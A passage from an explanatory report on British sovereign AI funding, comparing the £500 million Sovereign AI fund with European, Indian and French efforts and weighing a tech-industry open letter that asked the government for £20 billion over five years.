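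The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT will manage, plans to invest at least €100 million in each company and to lead funding rounds, according to Travers Smith. It will also invest in technologies other than AI, and private investors will provide some of its money, so the table overstates the public money available for AI. Still, Britain has no close equivalent, since even the British Business Bank's first investment in a company rarely exceeds £40 million. Travers Smith called the £500 million "modest" and said it would not be transformative on its own.

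India spends less than Britain, in total and per person. Its AI mission supports Sarvam AI, which has built a model with 105 billion parameters for Indian languages, but government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. Britain also compares well on public computing. France spent about $44 million to add roughly 1,500 AI chips to its Jean Zay supercomputer, Lawfare reported, while Britain's Isambard-AI has more than three times that number.

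### The request for £20 billion

Some technology companies want the government to spend far more. The September 2026 open letter to Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan asked for at least £20 billion over five years. The signatories that Woollacott named came from Cosine, PA Consulting, BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria. At least five of these eight have foreign parents or headquarters. HPE is American, Leonardo Italian, Telefónica Tech Spanish and Sopra Steria French, and the American company Jacobs has controlled PA Consulting since 2021.

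Most of the money would go on infrastructure for government, defence, universities and important industries. The signatories also wanted changes to planning and energy policy, and a faster way for public bodies to buy sovereign AI for urgent needs. They warned that countries without these things would depend on decisions made elsewhere. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, had similarly argued in July that Britain could not rely on allies and should do more to build a full set of its own technology.

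£20 billion over five years is £4 billion a year, 25 times the fund's annual spending if it spread £640 million over four years. The full £20 billion would pay for 26 machines like the £750 million national supercomputer planned for 2030. It includes guaranteed contracts and joint investment with companies, so the Treasury would not have to provide all of it in cash. But the companies asking for the money would sell much of what it bought, and several would send part of the profits abroad.

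In May, four months before the letter, Sovereign AI had ruled out "outspending larger economies". It is sensible to concentrate £500 million on a few fields, but this doesn't address the letter's main point, because a collection of successful startups would not give the NHS or the armed forces enough British computing power in an emergency. Four weeks after the letter, Healey's Budget provided just over £700 million for AI, about 3.5% of what the executives had asked for.
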